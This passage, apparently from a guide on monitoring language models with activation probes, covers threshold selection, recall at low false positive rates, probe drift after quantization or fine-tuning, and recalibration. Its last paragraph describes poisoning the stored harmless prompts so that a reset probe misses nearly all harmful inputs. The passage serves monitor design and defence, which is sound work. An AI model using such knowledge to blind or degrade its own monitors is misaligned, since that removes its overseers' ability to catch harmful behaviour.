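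Instead of fixing the false positive rate, Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors, in which false alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks. They also trained each type of probe 100 times from different random starting points and kept the version that did best on validation data. Another version often did much better on the test data, so choosing by test score would have inflated the results.

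If positives are too scarce for a validation set, the developer can fix the training settings in advance, as Tyagi and Heimersheim did for their main results, and then use all the held-out positives to measure recall.

### Rechecking after the probed model changes

A probe reads the activations of one version of a model. Updating the model changes the activations that the same text produces, so earlier test results may no longer apply.

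Duan trained probes for four properties on two open-weight models, then tested them without retraining after 12 kinds of updates to the models. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1% to 3% of cases, compared with 43% to 54% for fine-tuning. Across all updates, drops that large were most common for probes for personal information, at 57% of cases, and least common for probes for refusals, at 8%. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that fine-tuning does far more damage than quantization.

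AUROC again understated the problem. The median drop for Duan's high-stakes probes was only 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in recall at a 1% false positive rate. The individual recall figures are rough because each high-stakes test set had at most about 150 negatives.

Retrained probes recovered most of the lost performance, so the information was usually still in the activations but in a different direction. Duan also repaired the old probes without new labels by running the same texts through both versions of the model and learning a map between their activations. In all 111 cases that needed repair, this either recovered at least half of the lost AUROC or brought it back above 0.70.

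A probe can also fail after a model update that barely changes its AUROC. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, kept each probe and its threshold fixed through 16 updates to public models. In the worst case, the false positive rate rose from 1% to 15%. In their main cases where the false positive rate at least doubled or halved, AUROC changed by at most 0.006, and Duan's criteria, which use only AUROC, flagged none of these cases.

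An update that shifts all the scores together can change a probe's false positive rate without changing its AUROC. If the scores of harmless texts follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above the average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.03 above the new average, so it flags 15% of them. The AUROC stays the same because it depends only on how the texts are ranked, and the shift doesn't change their order.

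After a model update, a developer can correct a probe's false positive rate by running a stored set of harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold on their new scores. In the nine cases where Shire and Kim report testing this, it brought the rate back to its target without any new labels. Realigning the probe by mapping the activations was not enough by itself. One version left the false positive rate off target by a factor of more than 1.5 in every case they tested, so a developer who realigns a probe should reset its threshold too.

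The developer should also store the known positives and measure recall on them again after each update, because resetting the threshold does not show whether the probe still catches positives.

The stored negatives also need protection. With 1,000 prompts and a target of 1%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-highest score. If someone adds ten high-scoring harmful prompts to the set, those prompts take the top ten places and push the threshold above almost everything the probe should catch. When Shire and Kim simulated this, the reset probe flagged at most 1.7% of harmful prompts. Reading the 20 highest-scoring stored prompts before each reset would take a few minutes and should reveal deliberate tampering and labelling mistakes.
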